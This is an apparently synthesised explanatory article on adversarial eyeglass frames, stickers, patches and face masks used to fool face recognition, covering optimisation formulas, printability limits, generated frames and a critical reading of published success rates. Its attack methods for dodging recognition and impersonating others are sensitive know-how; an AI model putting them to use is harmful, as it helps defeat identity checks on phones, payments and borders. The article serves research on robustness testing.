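# Eyeglass, sticker, occlusion and face mask perturbations in robustness tests of face recognition

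## Face recognition systems and how attacks on them are scored

Face recognition is the automatic identification of people from photographs or video frames. People use it to unlock phones, banks to approve payments, and airports to check in passengers. Current systems rely on deep neural networks, which compute an answer from an image through many numerical operations. Anyone who can work out how the answer depends on each pixel can compute a change to the image that makes the answer wrong, even though a human viewer still sees the same person. Researchers call this change an adversarial perturbation, or simply a perturbation.

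Some perturbations spread faintly over the whole image. Others stay inside one part of the face where a person could wear an eyeglass frame, a few stickers, a rectangular patch, or a face mask over the nose and mouth. Tests with these local perturbations measure robustness, meaning how often a system still answers correctly under attack. Published results differ widely, partly because researchers set up their tests and count successes differently.

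### From a photograph to a decision

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, divide a typical system into a camera, a pre-processing module and a recognition model. Pre-processing turns the face to a standard position and crops it to a fixed size, for instance 224 × 224 pixels. The model then converts the pixel values into a feature vector, a list of usually several hundred numbers. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, but the distance between two vectors should be small for photographs of the same person and large for photographs of different people.

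Training produces this arrangement, and *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) names four systems that mark its development. FaceNet was trained on sets of three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else, until the matching pair lay closer together. SphereFace compared the angles between vectors instead. ArcFace added a fixed angular margin that the network has to meet during training, and AdaFace adapts that margin to the quality of the image. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, whereas an attacker leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the pixels, usually to increase the loss.

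A closed-set system picks one identity from a fixed list of people, all of whom appeared in its training photographs. Its last layer gives each person a probability, and the system picks the person with the highest. It therefore names someone on the list even when shown a stranger, unless the operator requires a minimum probability. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016), which introduced adversarial eyeglass frames, attacked three such classifiers, with 2,622, 143 and 10 people on their lists.

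Open-set systems have to deal with people who were absent from training. They compare the feature vector of the new photograph with that of a stored one, the gallery image, and accept a match if the two are similar enough. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between vectors *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Using it to check one claimed identity is called verification. To identify an unknown face, the system compares it with every image in the gallery and picks the closest. The same feature extractor can be used in both open-set and closed-set systems. In *FACESEC* (2021), a framework for testing face recognition under attack, Tong, Chen and colleagues made closed-set classifiers for 100 people by putting a new final layer on open-set models.

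The operator sets the similarity threshold by deciding how many false matches to tolerate. Tong and colleagues used a false acceptance rate of 0.001, at which one comparison in a thousand between different people passes as a match. In an invented example, an operator scores 10,000 pairs of photographs of different people and finds that ten pairs score above 0.30, so 0.30 becomes the threshold for that rate. Anna's gallery image has the vector (1, 0, 0) and Berta's has (0, 0, 1). A new photograph of Anna gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity is the sum of the products of their components, which is 0.6 with Anna and 0 with Berta. The system accepts the photograph as Anna because 0.6 is above the threshold.

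Now a perturbation moves the vector of the new photograph to (0.2, 0.98, 0). The score with Anna's gallery image drops to 0.2, below the threshold, so the system no longer recognises her. It does not mistake her for Berta either, since the score with Berta's image is still 0. A different perturbation might give (0.2, 0.89, 0.4), which scores 0.4 with Berta and counts as a match. Raising the threshold makes it harder for Anna to pass as Berta but easier for her to avoid being recognised. At a threshold of 0.5, the score of 0.4 with Berta would no longer be a match, but a much weaker perturbation that lowered Anna's score with her own image only to 0.45 would be enough to hide her.

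Actual thresholds range from a cosine of roughly 0.16 to 0.46 across the 15 openly available or self-trained models in *RobFR*, a benchmark by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020). *RobFR* lists them as squared distances *d* between vectors of length 1, which convert to cosines through *d* = 2 − 2 cos, so ArcFace's threshold of 1.432 is a cosine of about 0.28. Yang and colleagues chose each threshold to suit Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of 13,233 photographs, and did not fix a false acceptance rate. Success rates from *RobFR* and *FACESEC* are therefore based on different thresholds, even where the model has the same name.

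### What the attacker wants and knows

Sharif and colleagues distinguished two attack goals, a distinction that later work has kept. In dodging, which some papers call evasion or a non-targeted attack, the attacker wants the system to fail to recognise the person. In impersonation, or a targeted attack, the attacker wants the system to mistake the person for a specific other person.

Impersonation should be harder than dodging because fewer outcomes count as success. On a closed-set list of 100 people, any of the 99 wrong answers counts as a successful dodge, but only one of them as a successful impersonation. Sharif and colleagues also hypothesized that when the list is long, other identities may lie between the attacker and the target, so the perturbed image has to cross several decision boundaries. They suggested this after simulated eyeglass frames succeeded in every dodging attempt but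 only 91.67% of impersonation attempts on the 2,622-person classifier. The evidence is thin, because they used three images each of 20 people. The shortfall is therefore five failed attempts out of 60, and two unlucky pairs of attacker and target could account for all five.

The rule that impersonation is harder than dodging is even less reliable for open-set systems. Yang and colleagues call impersonation generally harder, but their own tests mostly found the opposite when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. They searched for the faintest whole-image noise that achieved each goal, and impersonation needed less noise than dodging on 14 of the 15 models. For ArcFace, the strongest attack needed a typical change of 0.64 brightness steps per pixel (out of 255) for impersonation and 0.79 for dodging. The threshold probably explains some of this difference. Photographs of two strangers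 start with a similarity score near zero and have to reach only 0.28, while two photographs of one person start with a high score that has to fall to the same threshold. This can't be the full explanation, because impersonation also needed less noise on the model with the highest cosine threshold. The rule is most reliable for closed-set systems and for attackers who know little about their target. For that combination, the appendix to *FACESEC* (2021) records success rates as low as 0%.

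Attack results depend on what the attacker knows as well as on the goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's architecture and learned weights and can calculate the effect of every pixel. An attacker without that access can send the system many trial images and observe its answers, or can use a transfer attack, which computes the perturbation on a substitute model in the hope that it also works on the target. Tong and colleagues preferred transfer attacks because querying requires many online probes. They graded the attacker's knowledge in four levels: none, the training photographs only, the architecture only, or both. An attacker with both can rebuild the system offline, so robustness is lowest at this level and highest when the attacker has no knowledge. Where the architecture was unknown, they computed the perturbation against several substitutes at once, reasoning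 that a pattern that misleads several models is more likely to mislead another.

Perturbations also differ in how many images they must work on. An individual perturbation is fitted to one image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern meant to work on many faces, which makes it easier for the attacker to use but harder to compute. Tong and colleagues compute it by taking a batch of photographs and repeatedly raising the loss on whichever photograph currently has the lowest loss. They did this only for dodging and left universal impersonation as an open problem. Sharif and colleagues took an intermediate approach with their printed frames. They fitted one pattern to a set of photographs of a single wearer, so that it tolerated changes in pose and expression but did not have to work on anyone else.

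### Four local perturbations and their digital stand-ins

The eyeglass perturbation recolours the front of a spectacle frame. The sticker perturbation used by Tong and colleagues fills rectangles on the forehead and both cheeks. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) describes the rectangular occlusion attack (ROA), in which the attacker chooses both the position and the content of a single rectangle. The face mask perturbation puts a grid of coloured cells on a mask over the nose and mouth. In each case, a grid of ones and zeros called a region mask marks the pixels that may change.

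The baseline for comparison is small noise over the whole image. Evaluators usually compute it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the model's error and clips them to an allowed range, in *FACESEC* at most 8 of 255 brightness steps. Such noise is too faint to be printed and worn. Sharif and colleagues dodged recognition in every attempt with changes to the whole face that averaged 1.7 steps per pixel, but they found that printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 steps, enough to hide changes that small. Local perturbations avoid this problem by making large changes in a small area.

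Most tests of local perturbations involve no printed object. Wu and colleagues use the term "physically realizable attack" for a digital simulation of an object an attacker could make and wear. They deliberately leave out printability and changes of viewpoint because they want to test defences. Digital tests are also faster, since a computer can alter an image hundreds of times during one attack, whereas each real object must be made, worn and photographed.

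Tong and colleagues argue that such simulations give a lower bound on robustness to real objects. The simulated attacker can set each permitted pixel to any value, while the wearer of a real object is limited to the colours that survive printing, lighting and the camera. The simulated attacker can therefore produce every image the wearer can, and others too. The best simulated attack must do at least as well as the best real one, so the system's accuracy under simulation can be no higher than its accuracy against the object.

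The argument holds only if the search comes close to the best available perturbation, which gradient methods do not guarantee. The simulation must also include every effect the object has on the picture, but a real frame or mask has depth, casts shadows and may disturb the pre-processing that aligns the face. The bound is therefore a reasonable working assumption, not a proven result. A system that withstands the simulation will probably withstand the real object, but one that fails the simulation may still recognise a person wearing it.

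Recent measurements suggest how large the gap between simulated and physical attacks can be. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, computed stripe and chevron patterns for face paint, used an image generator to apply them to photographs, and then painted three of them on 20 volunteers. For the strongest pattern, ten recognition models averaged an accuracy of 0.262 on the generated images and 0.802 on the painted faces. Accuracy rose from 0.693 to 0.828 for a second optimised pattern and from 0.880 to 0.949 for a random one. The three patterns kept the same order on average, but the difference between the two optimised patterns shrank from 43 percentage points to under 3, and their order reversed on three of the ten models. Some of the weakening is due to the photographs, because the volunteers sat for high-quality pictures in even light, which are easier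 to recognise than the LFW images used in the simulation. Several volunteers nevertheless reported that their phones would not unlock, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that phones apply a stricter threshold.

The complaint applies to more than face paint, which is not one of the four carriers compared here. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), which covers printed patches of all kinds, criticizes digital evaluations for ignoring the strength a patch loses when it is made physical, and physical tests for often presenting isolated successes. Wei and colleagues also find that perturbations lose much of their effect after realistic capture if their designers ignored the camera's processing, and that the field still has no standard benchmark for real conditions.

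### Success rates and their sampling error

The attack success rate is the share of test images on which the attack reaches its goal. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the system still identifies correctly. For dodging, Tong and colleagues calculate the success rate as 1 − accuracy. A classifier that correctly identifies 97% of unaltered photographs therefore has a dodging rate of 3% before any attack, unless the testers first exclude the photographs it misidentifies. The formula does not work for impersonation, because an image identified as a third person is a failure for both the attacker and the system.

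Small changes in the counting rule can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In experiments by Sharif and colleagues, one wearer was recognized as his assigned target in 87.87% of his photographs. When they also required the winning probability to exceed a threshold, the figure fell to 48.48%.

Measured success rates also vary by chance. If an attack has a true success rate *p* and the testers try it on *n* independent images, the standard error of the measured rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 100 this is 0.05. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 10 percentage points either way, so a measured 50% is compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 60%. Tong and colleagues used samples of this size, testing on 100 photographs, one per person, in both the closed-set and open-set settings.

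| True success rate | Margin for one rate (100 images) | Margin for the difference between two such rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ± 9.8 points | ± 13.9 points |
| 70% (or 30%) | ± 9.0 points | ± 12.7 points |
| 90% (or 10%) | ± 5.9 points | ± 8.3 points |

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, but results there are still uncertain. An attack that succeeds on all 100 images could easily have a true success rate of 97%. The last column assumes a separate set of images for each attack. When both attacks run on the same photographs, the margin depends on how often their outcomes differ. If they differ on 20 of 100 images, the margin is about 9 points for attacks of similar strength. Papers seldom report that count, and the two totals alone cannot show which attack is stronger when they are less than about 10 points apart in the middle of the scale.

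Results for universal perturbations are less certain because Tong and colleagues apply one pattern to each batch of test photographs. With 20 photographs to a batch, 100 photographs yield only five patterns. Attacks on photographs in the same batch tend to succeed or fail together, so the true margin of error is wider than the one in the table.

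## Where a perturbation may go and how much it may change

Researchers compute eyeglass, sticker, rectangle and face mask perturbations by solving nearly the same optimisation problem. The types differ in which pixels may change, how much each pixel may change, and how fine the pattern can be. These limits vary so much between types that success rates mean little unless the limits are reported with them.

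### One formula for every type

Tong and colleagues in *FACESEC* and Wu and colleagues write a dodging attack on a closed-set system in essentially the same way:

maximise loss(*S*(*x* + *M*·*δ*), *y*) over *δ*, with ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*

Here *x* is the original photograph, stored as three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), *y* is the person it shows, and *S* is the recognition system. The perturbation *δ* has one entry for every number in the photograph. Multiplying each entry of *δ* by the matching entry of the region mask *M* removes every change outside the permitted area. Suppose four neighbouring values are 100, 120, 140 and 160, the region mask is 0, 1, 1 and 0, and *δ* is 50, 50, −30 and 10. The perturbed values are then 100, 170, 110 and 160.

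‖*δ*‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, and *ε* is its upper limit. A limit of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8 brightness steps, whereas 255/255 allows any colour. The loss for a closed-set system is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the right person. The loss rises from about 0.1 to 2.3 when that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

The other goals and systems need only small changes to the formula. In the table, *y*ₜ is the target, the person the attacker wants to pass for, *g* is the gallery image of the person in the photograph, and *g*ₜ is the gallery image of the target. The distance *d* is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

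| System and goal | Optimisation problem |
|---|---|
| Closed-set dodging | maximise loss(*S*(*x* + *M*·*δ*), *y*) |
| Closed-set impersonation | minimise loss(*S*(*x* + *M*·*δ*), *y*ₜ) |
| Open-set dodging | maximise *d*(*S*(*x* + *M*·*δ*), *S*(*g*)) |
| Open-set impersonation | minimise *d*(*S*(*x* + *M*·*δ*), *S*(*g*ₜ)) |

In the earlier example, the dodging perturbation raised the distance to Anna's gallery image from 0.4 to 0.8, and the impersonation perturbation lowered the distance to Berta's gallery image from 1 to 0.6. None of the four problems includes the acceptance threshold, because evaluators apply it only afterwards.

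For an opaque object, the plus sign is shorthand for replacing pixels. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) also write a sum in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, but they explain in a footnote that they overwrite the pixels inside the frame with the pattern's own colours. With one photograph and a bound that allows the full range of pixel values, adding and overwriting can produce the same images. The results differ when many faces share a pattern or when the pattern is coarse. Taken literally, the face mask formula in *FACESEC* adds the mask's colours to the covered skin, so traces of the mouth could show through where cloth would hide them.

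### One step of projected gradient descent

A 224 × 224 photograph contains 50,176 pixels and therefore 150,528 numbers, far too many for anyone to try out combinations. Each step of PGD therefore starts from the gradient, which gives for each colour value the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Wu and colleagues write one step as

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ)))

where *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps, ∇*L* is the gradient and *α* is the step size. The sign function keeps the direction of each entry and discards its size, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount. Proj, the projection, does the clipping.

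A colour value might start at 120, with a bound of 8 and a step size of 3. If the loss rises with brightness at this point, the first two steps give 123 and 126. The third would give 129, which is 9 above the start, so the projection sets it to 128. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. For impersonation, the program steps against the gradient to lower the loss for the target.

Published attacks differ in how they calculate each step and how many steps they take. For eyeglass frames, Wu and colleagues divide the gradient by its largest entry and multiply by 20, so the most sensitive value changes by 20 brightness levels while insensitive ones barely change. Tong and colleagues' version in *FACESEC* adds momentum, a share of the previous direction, to steady the search. For a face mask, it updates the colours of a coarse grid and then warps the grid onto the face. *FACESEC* uses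 40 steps for whole-image noise and 200 for the three wearable types.

### Area, bound and free numbers

The table compares the perturbation types for a 224 × 224 image. A free number is one the attacker can set independently. The last column gives the largest possible Euclidean size of each perturbation (the square root of the sum of squared changes), with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Perturbation | Location | Share of image | Bound per colour value | Free numbers | Largest Euclidean size |
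|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image noise | Everywhere | 100% | 8/255 | 150,528 | 12 |
| Eyeglass frame | Around the eyes | 6.5% | Full range | about 9,800 | 99 |
| Rectangle, 100 × 50 pixels | Wherever a search finds the loss highest | 10% | Full range | 15,000, plus the position | 122 |
| Stickers | Forehead and both cheeks | about 20% | Full range | about 30,100 | 174 |
| Face mask | Nose, mouth and lower cheeks | about 25% before warping | Full range | 384 | 196 |

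Sharif and colleagues measured the frame's area in their 2016 experiments, after aligning the face. With a tighter crop, the same frame would cover a larger percentage of the image. Wu and colleagues state a bound of 255/2 for their rectangle, but they start from mid-grey, so a change of half the range in either direction can reach every colour.

In *FACESEC*, the face mask fills 80 × 160 pixels, more than any other local perturbation type, but its pattern is a grid of 8 × 16 coloured cells, each covering 10 × 10 pixels before warping. With three colour values for each of the 128 cells, the mask has 384 adjustable values, about one twenty-fifth as many as the much smaller eyeglass frame.

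Which perturbation is larger depends on the measure. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists three common measures: the number of pixels changed, the Euclidean size and the largest single change. An eyeglass frame is far smaller than whole-image noise by the first measure and far larger by the other two. The Euclidean size of whole-image noise at 8/255 can reach √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12. That of a frame can reach √9,784, or about 99, if every value in it changes from one end of the scale to the other. A mid-grey pixel can change by only half the scale, so the actual maximum for a frame is between 49 and 99, depending on the photograph.

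The size of a perturbation matters for defences designed against small noise. Randomized smoothing, for instance, classifies many copies of a photograph with random noise added and takes the most frequent answer. Wu and colleagues tested it on whole-image attacks with a Euclidean size of up to 3. At size 3, the best smoothed classifier identified 82.98% of the photographs, against 3.19% for the undefended one. But a change of that size, spread evenly over an eyeglass frame, shifts each pixel value by less than 8 brightness steps, which is only a slight tint. A frame with a bold pattern is a much larger change than any in that test.

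Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on images that an attack has altered, can extend the defence to larger changes, but the classifier becomes less accurate on unaltered photographs. When Wu and colleagues raised the bound in stages to 32 brightness steps, that accuracy fell from 98.94% to 80.85%. Even at that bound, the noise has a Euclidean size of at most 49. A large change does not always fool a recogniser, since people remain recognisable in ordinary glasses, but good results against small noise are not evidence that a recogniser is safe against an eyeglass frame.

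### Limits set by printing, movement and the camera

Researchers build the further limits on a real object into the optimisation in three main ways.

One is smoothness. Cameras blur very sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so Sharif and colleagues penalise total variation (TV). For a perturbation with value *r*ᵢ,ⱼ in row *i* and column *j*, it is

TV(*r*) = Σ √((*r*ᵢ,ⱼ − *r*ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (*r*ᵢ,ⱼ − *r*ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

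summed over all pixels. A square of 10 × 10 pixels in one colour scores 0. If the left half is black (0) and the right half white (1), each of the ten rows contributes a single jump of 1, and the score is 10. A chessboard of single pixels scores about 130. A gradual change from black to white across the square also scores 10, so the penalty falls on patterns that keep alternating and hardly at all on one clean edge.

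Printers add a limit on colour. The non-printability score (NPS) of a colour *p̂* is the product of its distances to a set *P* of colours that the printer can reproduce:

NPS(*p̂*) = ∏ |*p̂* − *p*|, over all *p* in *P*

A pixel's score is the product of the distances between its colour and each printable colour, so it is zero if the colour is printable. The score for a pattern is the sum over its pixels. Suppose a printer could produce only three greys, at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A grey of 0.5 would score 0, and pure white would score 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. Sharif and colleagues reduced the printable colours to 30 representatives, because their photographed palette had more than 10,000 and the product over all of them took too long to compute.

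For impersonation with a printed frame, they then minimised

Σ loss(*S*(*x* + *r*), *y*ₜ) + *κ*₁ · TV(*r*) + *κ*₂ · NPS(*r*)

where the sum runs over several photographs of the wearer and the two constants set the weight of each penalty. Unlike the region mask, these penalties forbid nothing. The program will accept an unprintable colour if it lowers the loss enough. The cost shows up later, on the printed object. In a statistical model of their 2018 trials, Sharif and colleagues found that moving from the bottom to the top of the measured range of non-printability cut the odds of success to about a third.

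To account for movement and changes in lighting, expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the loss on one image with the average loss over randomly shifted, rotated, rescaled or brightened versions of it. For example, suppose one pattern produces a loss of 9 in its exact position and 0 when it slips a pixel to either side, while another produces a loss of 6 in all three positions. The first has the higher loss on a single image, but its average is only 3, so averaging favours the second. How demanding this is depends on the range of transformations. In 2016 Sharif and colleagues moved the frame by up to three pixels and turned it by up to four degrees at each step, whereas the typical settings in the survey by Wang and colleagues include rotations of 15 degrees either way and images shrunk to a quarter of their size. That survey counts any attack that optimises over transformations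 as EOT, so the label alone is weak evidence of how robust a pattern is.

Digital comparisons do not apply printing limits evenly. In *FACESEC*, Tong and colleagues restrict the face mask perturbation to a coarse grid because cloth cannot hold fine printed detail, but they let eyeglass frames and stickers vary from pixel to pixel. Their optimisation does not penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels or unprintable colours.

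### Limits on how suspicious the object looks

An object can be printable and still attract attention. Wu and colleagues call a perturbation unsuspicious if it covers a small part of the object and resembles something people already see, as stickers on a stop sign resemble vandalism. Limiting total variation makes patterns smoother, so cameras capture them more reliably and they look more natural. The non-printability score measures only how well a printer can reproduce the colors, not how natural the pattern looks.

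No one has found a satisfactory formula for inconspicuousness. Sharif and colleagues tried adjusting solid colours gradually and generating symmetric or repeating patterns, with little success, partly because real frames are not necessarily symmetric. They then trained a network to produce frames that a second network could not tell from 16,680 images of real designs. When they asked 301 people to sort frames into real and computer-generated, participants marked 61% of the real designs as real and 49% of the network's frames for digital attacks. The figure was 31% for frames without any bound on colour changes and 30% for frames with a bound (*ε*) of 0.47, or about 120 brightness steps, so tightening the bound to that level did not make the frames look more real to participants.

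How much this limit matters depends on the setting. A guard watching an airport camera may notice a garish frame, but nobody watches a person unlock a phone. Software can also limit the size of a perturbation. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) gives liveness detection, an automatic check that the face in front of the camera is live, as one reason to keep the total sticker area small.

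### Type, area and place change together

An eyeglass frame differs from a face mask in area, location and resolution. Whole-image noise differs from both in these properties and in the bound on how much it may change the image. If one type of perturbation succeeds more often than another, the success rates alone don't show which difference was responsible. Experiments that vary one property within a single type suggest that each property can matter.

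The area of a perturbation has a large effect on accuracy. Wu and colleagues placed a square patch at random positions on faces and varied only its size. The undefended classifier's accuracy was 99.30% with no patch, 80.69% when the patch covered 5% of the image, 41.21% at 10%, 9.76% at 20% and 5.75% at 25%. If only area mattered, a patch the size of an eyeglass frame would leave accuracy near 69% and one the size of a face mask near 6%. The test does not fully isolate area, because a larger patch also hides more of the face and has more values that the attacker can choose. Enlarging eyeglass frames can also strengthen an attack. In the 2016 trials of Sharif and colleagues, one wearer could not dodge one of the classifiers until the researchers enlarged his frame from about 6% of the image to 10%. According to Wei and colleagues, the small area of eyeglasses motivated the larger patches and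 hat stickers that followed.

The position of a patch can matter more than its area. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports that trimming the top of a forehead patch made little difference, while removing the strip just above the eyebrows almost eliminated the effect. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) notes that many attack designers nevertheless choose the position in advance from experience and optimise only the pattern. Shape seems to matter less. When Sharif and colleagues tried six new eyeglass frame shapes, three did about as well as the original, and overall success did not improve.

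The same 2018 paper provides the clearest test of the bound. With colour changes limited to 0.47, frames dodged all four classifiers in every attempt, as they did without a bound, and impersonation succeeded in 78% to 100% of attempts, compared with 88% to 100% without a bound. With a limit of 0.12, dodging succeeded in only 37% to 85% of attempts and impersonation in at most 13%, although these attacks also ran for 100 steps instead of 300.

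On a 224 × 224 image, the 0.12 bound limits a frame to a Euclidean size of about 12, the same as whole-image noise at 8/255. Such frames dodged Sharif and colleagues' ten-person classifier in 37% of attempts, while whole-image noise at 8/255 defeated the undefended ten-person classifier of Wu and colleagues on every test photograph. This comparison overstates the advantage of whole-image noise, because Sharif and colleagues used a stricter definition of success and had trained their classifier on faces with glasses. It still suggests that, for a given Euclidean size, spreading the change over the whole image works considerably better.

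Resolution is the least explored of the four. *On adversarial patches* (2019) describes a nose patch of coloured cells that failed even in digital tests when it was fewer than six cells high, but removing rows also shrinks the patch, so the failure may not be due to resolution alone. If the attacker knows the model fully, a coarse grid cannot improve the attack, because a pixel-level pattern in the same region could reproduce any grid. It might help against an unknown model, since a pattern with few adjustable values is less able to exploit quirks of the substitute model used to design it.

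To isolate the effect of resolution, an evaluator would have to compute a pixel-level pattern and a grid for the same face mask region, with the same bound and number of steps. To isolate the effect of location, the evaluator would have to move a patch of fixed size and resolution from the eyes to the cheeks to the mouth. An unoptimised object of the same size is a useful control in both cases, because covering part of a face can cause errors by itself. In the 2025 forehead tests, a rectangle of plain noise barely affected ArcFace but had some effect on FaceNet.

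## Eyeglass frames

Much of the later work on wearable perturbations builds on the eyeglass frame. Wei and colleagues credit the 2016 frames with setting the pattern for physical attacks on face recognition, and Tong and colleagues chose them in *FACESEC* to represent physically realizable attacks. The early success rates are high, but they come from tests with three wearers and classifiers that distinguished among a small number of people.

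### Why a frame makes a good carrier

Many people wear glasses, so a bystander has little reason to pay attention to them. Sharif and colleagues also valued deniability, because someone whom a shop's cameras fail to recognise can plausibly blame chance.

The nose and ears hold a frame in place, and pre-processing aligns the face to a standard position, so a pattern on the frame falls on nearly the same pixels in every photograph. The front of a frame is also almost flat. In *On adversarial patches*, one flat projection was enough to place a pattern on glasses in a photograph, but a sticker that curved with the face needed a separate projection for each cell of its grid.

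A frame also crosses the part of the face where perturbations seem to work best. In the same experiments, which covered glasses, forehead and nose, patches worked better when they were larger and closer to the eyes. One drawback is that glasses are common in training photographs, so a recogniser may already be robust to them or even associate them with a particular person.

### The 2016 attack

The program starts with a frame in one solid colour and changes its colours by gradient descent for at most 300 steps, to lower the probability that the face is recognised as the wearer or raise the probability that it is recognised as the target. The face is already in its standard pose, so the program draws the frame at a reference position over the eyes and shifts it slightly at every step. For worn frames, the smoothness and printability penalties also restrict the colours. Computing one worn frame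 could take 4.4 hours on a laptop, so Sharif and colleagues tried few weights for the two penalties, and better-tuned weights might have produced more effective frames.

In the digital trials, the frames failed only in a few impersonation attempts against the classifier for 2,622 people. The worn trials did not include that classifier, the largest, because its training data did not cover the people available to wear the frames. A classifier always misidentifies people it was not trained to recognize, so a successful dodge would not show that the frames had any effect.

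The first three authors wore the frames. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each frame was worn for one session of 30 to 50 photographs. Both classifiers had correctly identified the three in every photograph taken without the frames.

| Wearer | People on the list | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above the acceptance threshold |
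|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer | 10 | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| Bhagavatula | 10 | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| Sharif (larger frame) | 10 | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| Bauer | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bhagavatula | 143 | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| Sharif | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked for every wearer, but the success of impersonation depended heavily on the pairing of wearer and target. On the 143-person list, two wearers passed as their targets in every photograph, and the third did so in about one photograph in six. The thresholds in the last column are minimum probabilities of 0.85 and 0.90. With these thresholds, the classifiers still accepted about 92% of genuine photographs. Photographs from one session share a wearer, a frame and a room, so the table effectively contains six independent trials of each goal, and an average over six pairings is weak evidence of how the next pairing would perform.

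Sharif, who needed the larger frame, was the only person on the ten-person list who wore glasses in the training photographs. The team suspected that the classifier had learned to associate glasses with him, in which case any frame would have pushed its prediction back towards him.

The 2016 experiments also tested Face++, a commercial service that the team trained on the same ten people and could access only through queries. Their program kept 25 candidate frames and repeatedly adjusted them to be more like those that scored best. It succeeded in all four impersonations it attempted, with an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair of attacker and target. These frames existed only in digital images, and impersonation is easier when the system has only ten people to choose from.

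### Frames that resemble real designs

The 2016 frames had bright, irregular patterns that people often thought were computer-generated. In a 2019 journal follow-up, Sharif and colleagues replaced the direct search over colours with adversarial generative nets (AGNs). An AGN has a generator that produces frame patterns, a discriminator that estimates whether a pattern is a real design, and the face classifier under attack, which stays unchanged.

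The generator *G* turns a list *z* of 25 random numbers into an image of a frame. The discriminator *D* gives each image a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means real. Training adjusts *D* to maximise

Σ log *D*(real design) + Σ log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))

and adjusts *G* to minimise the second sum. Suppose *D* gives 0.9 to one real design and 0.2 to one generated frame. With natural logarithms, the total is −0.11 − 0.22 = −0.33. If the generator improves until its frame scores 0.6, the second term drops to −0.92 and the total to −1.02. The generator has gained, and the next update of the discriminator tries to win the difference back.

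The generator's second objective is to fool the face classifier. For dodging, it maximises the summed probabilities of all other people minus the probability of the wearer. This equals 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the wearer's probability, because the probabilities add up to 1. For impersonation, it maximises 2*p* − 1, where *p* is now the target's probability. The program computes a direction in which to change the generator for each objective, scales the two directions to equal length and averages them, with a weight of one quarter on realism and three quarters on fooling the classifier. It stops once the classifier is fooled, or after at most one pass through the collection of real designs, because longer runs produced conspicuous frames.

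The team found the real designs through an image search and kept 8,340 clean pictures of glasses. They transferred the colours and textures to one fixed frame shape and shifted every colour into the range of their printer. Because the examples contained only printable colours, the method no longer needed a separate penalty for printability.

### Success rates of the generated frames

Sharif and colleagues tested AGNs on four classifiers, which used either VGG or OpenFace to extract features and recognised either 10 or 143 people. They first tested ordinary frames, made by a generator not trained to fool the classifiers. These frames dodged the 143-person VGG classifier in 27% of attempts, so the team added pictures with glasses to the classifiers' training data. After that, ordinary frames still dodged the two VGG classifiers in 3% and 5% of attempts and the two OpenFace classifiers in 14%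 and 22%. An attack's dodging rate includes such errors, which occur even without an optimised pattern.

On digital images, dodging with AGN frames succeeded against all four classifiers in every attempt. Impersonation succeeded in every attempt on the ten-person lists and in 88% and 90% of attempts on the longer ones. The 2016 method did about as well, with 98% and 88% on the longer lists, although it did not have to account for printing limits in this test.

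The two methods differed much more when the same three people wore the frames and moved their heads in front of a video camera. The table shows the published results averaged over the four classifiers.

| Wearer | Dodging, 2016 method | Dodging, AGN | Impersonation, 2016 method | Impersonation, AGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | 9% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Bauer | 96% | 99% | 50% | 70% |
| Bhagavatula | 95% | 99% | 43% | 64% |
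| All three | 67% | 97% | 31% | 68% |

Nearly all of the 30-point gain in dodging comes from one wearer. For Bauer and Bhagavatula, the older method already worked in about 95% of video frames. For Sharif, it never worked on three of the four classifiers. He wore glasses in his training photographs, but that is very unlikely to be the whole reason this time, because the new training data put glasses on everyone. The difference in dodging was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), but the team's test treated the 12 pairings of wearer and classifier as separate cases even though they involve only three faces.

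The impersonation average is also inflated by target selection. When a target proved too difficult, often because the pattern contained extreme colours that did not print well, the team drew another at random. They went through 22 targets to obtain the 12 results in the average, and one of those 12 succeeded in only 3% of video frames. If the 10 abandoned targets count as complete failures, the average falls from 68% to 37%. The older method's 31% was measured on the 12 remaining targets, so the comparison favours AGNs.

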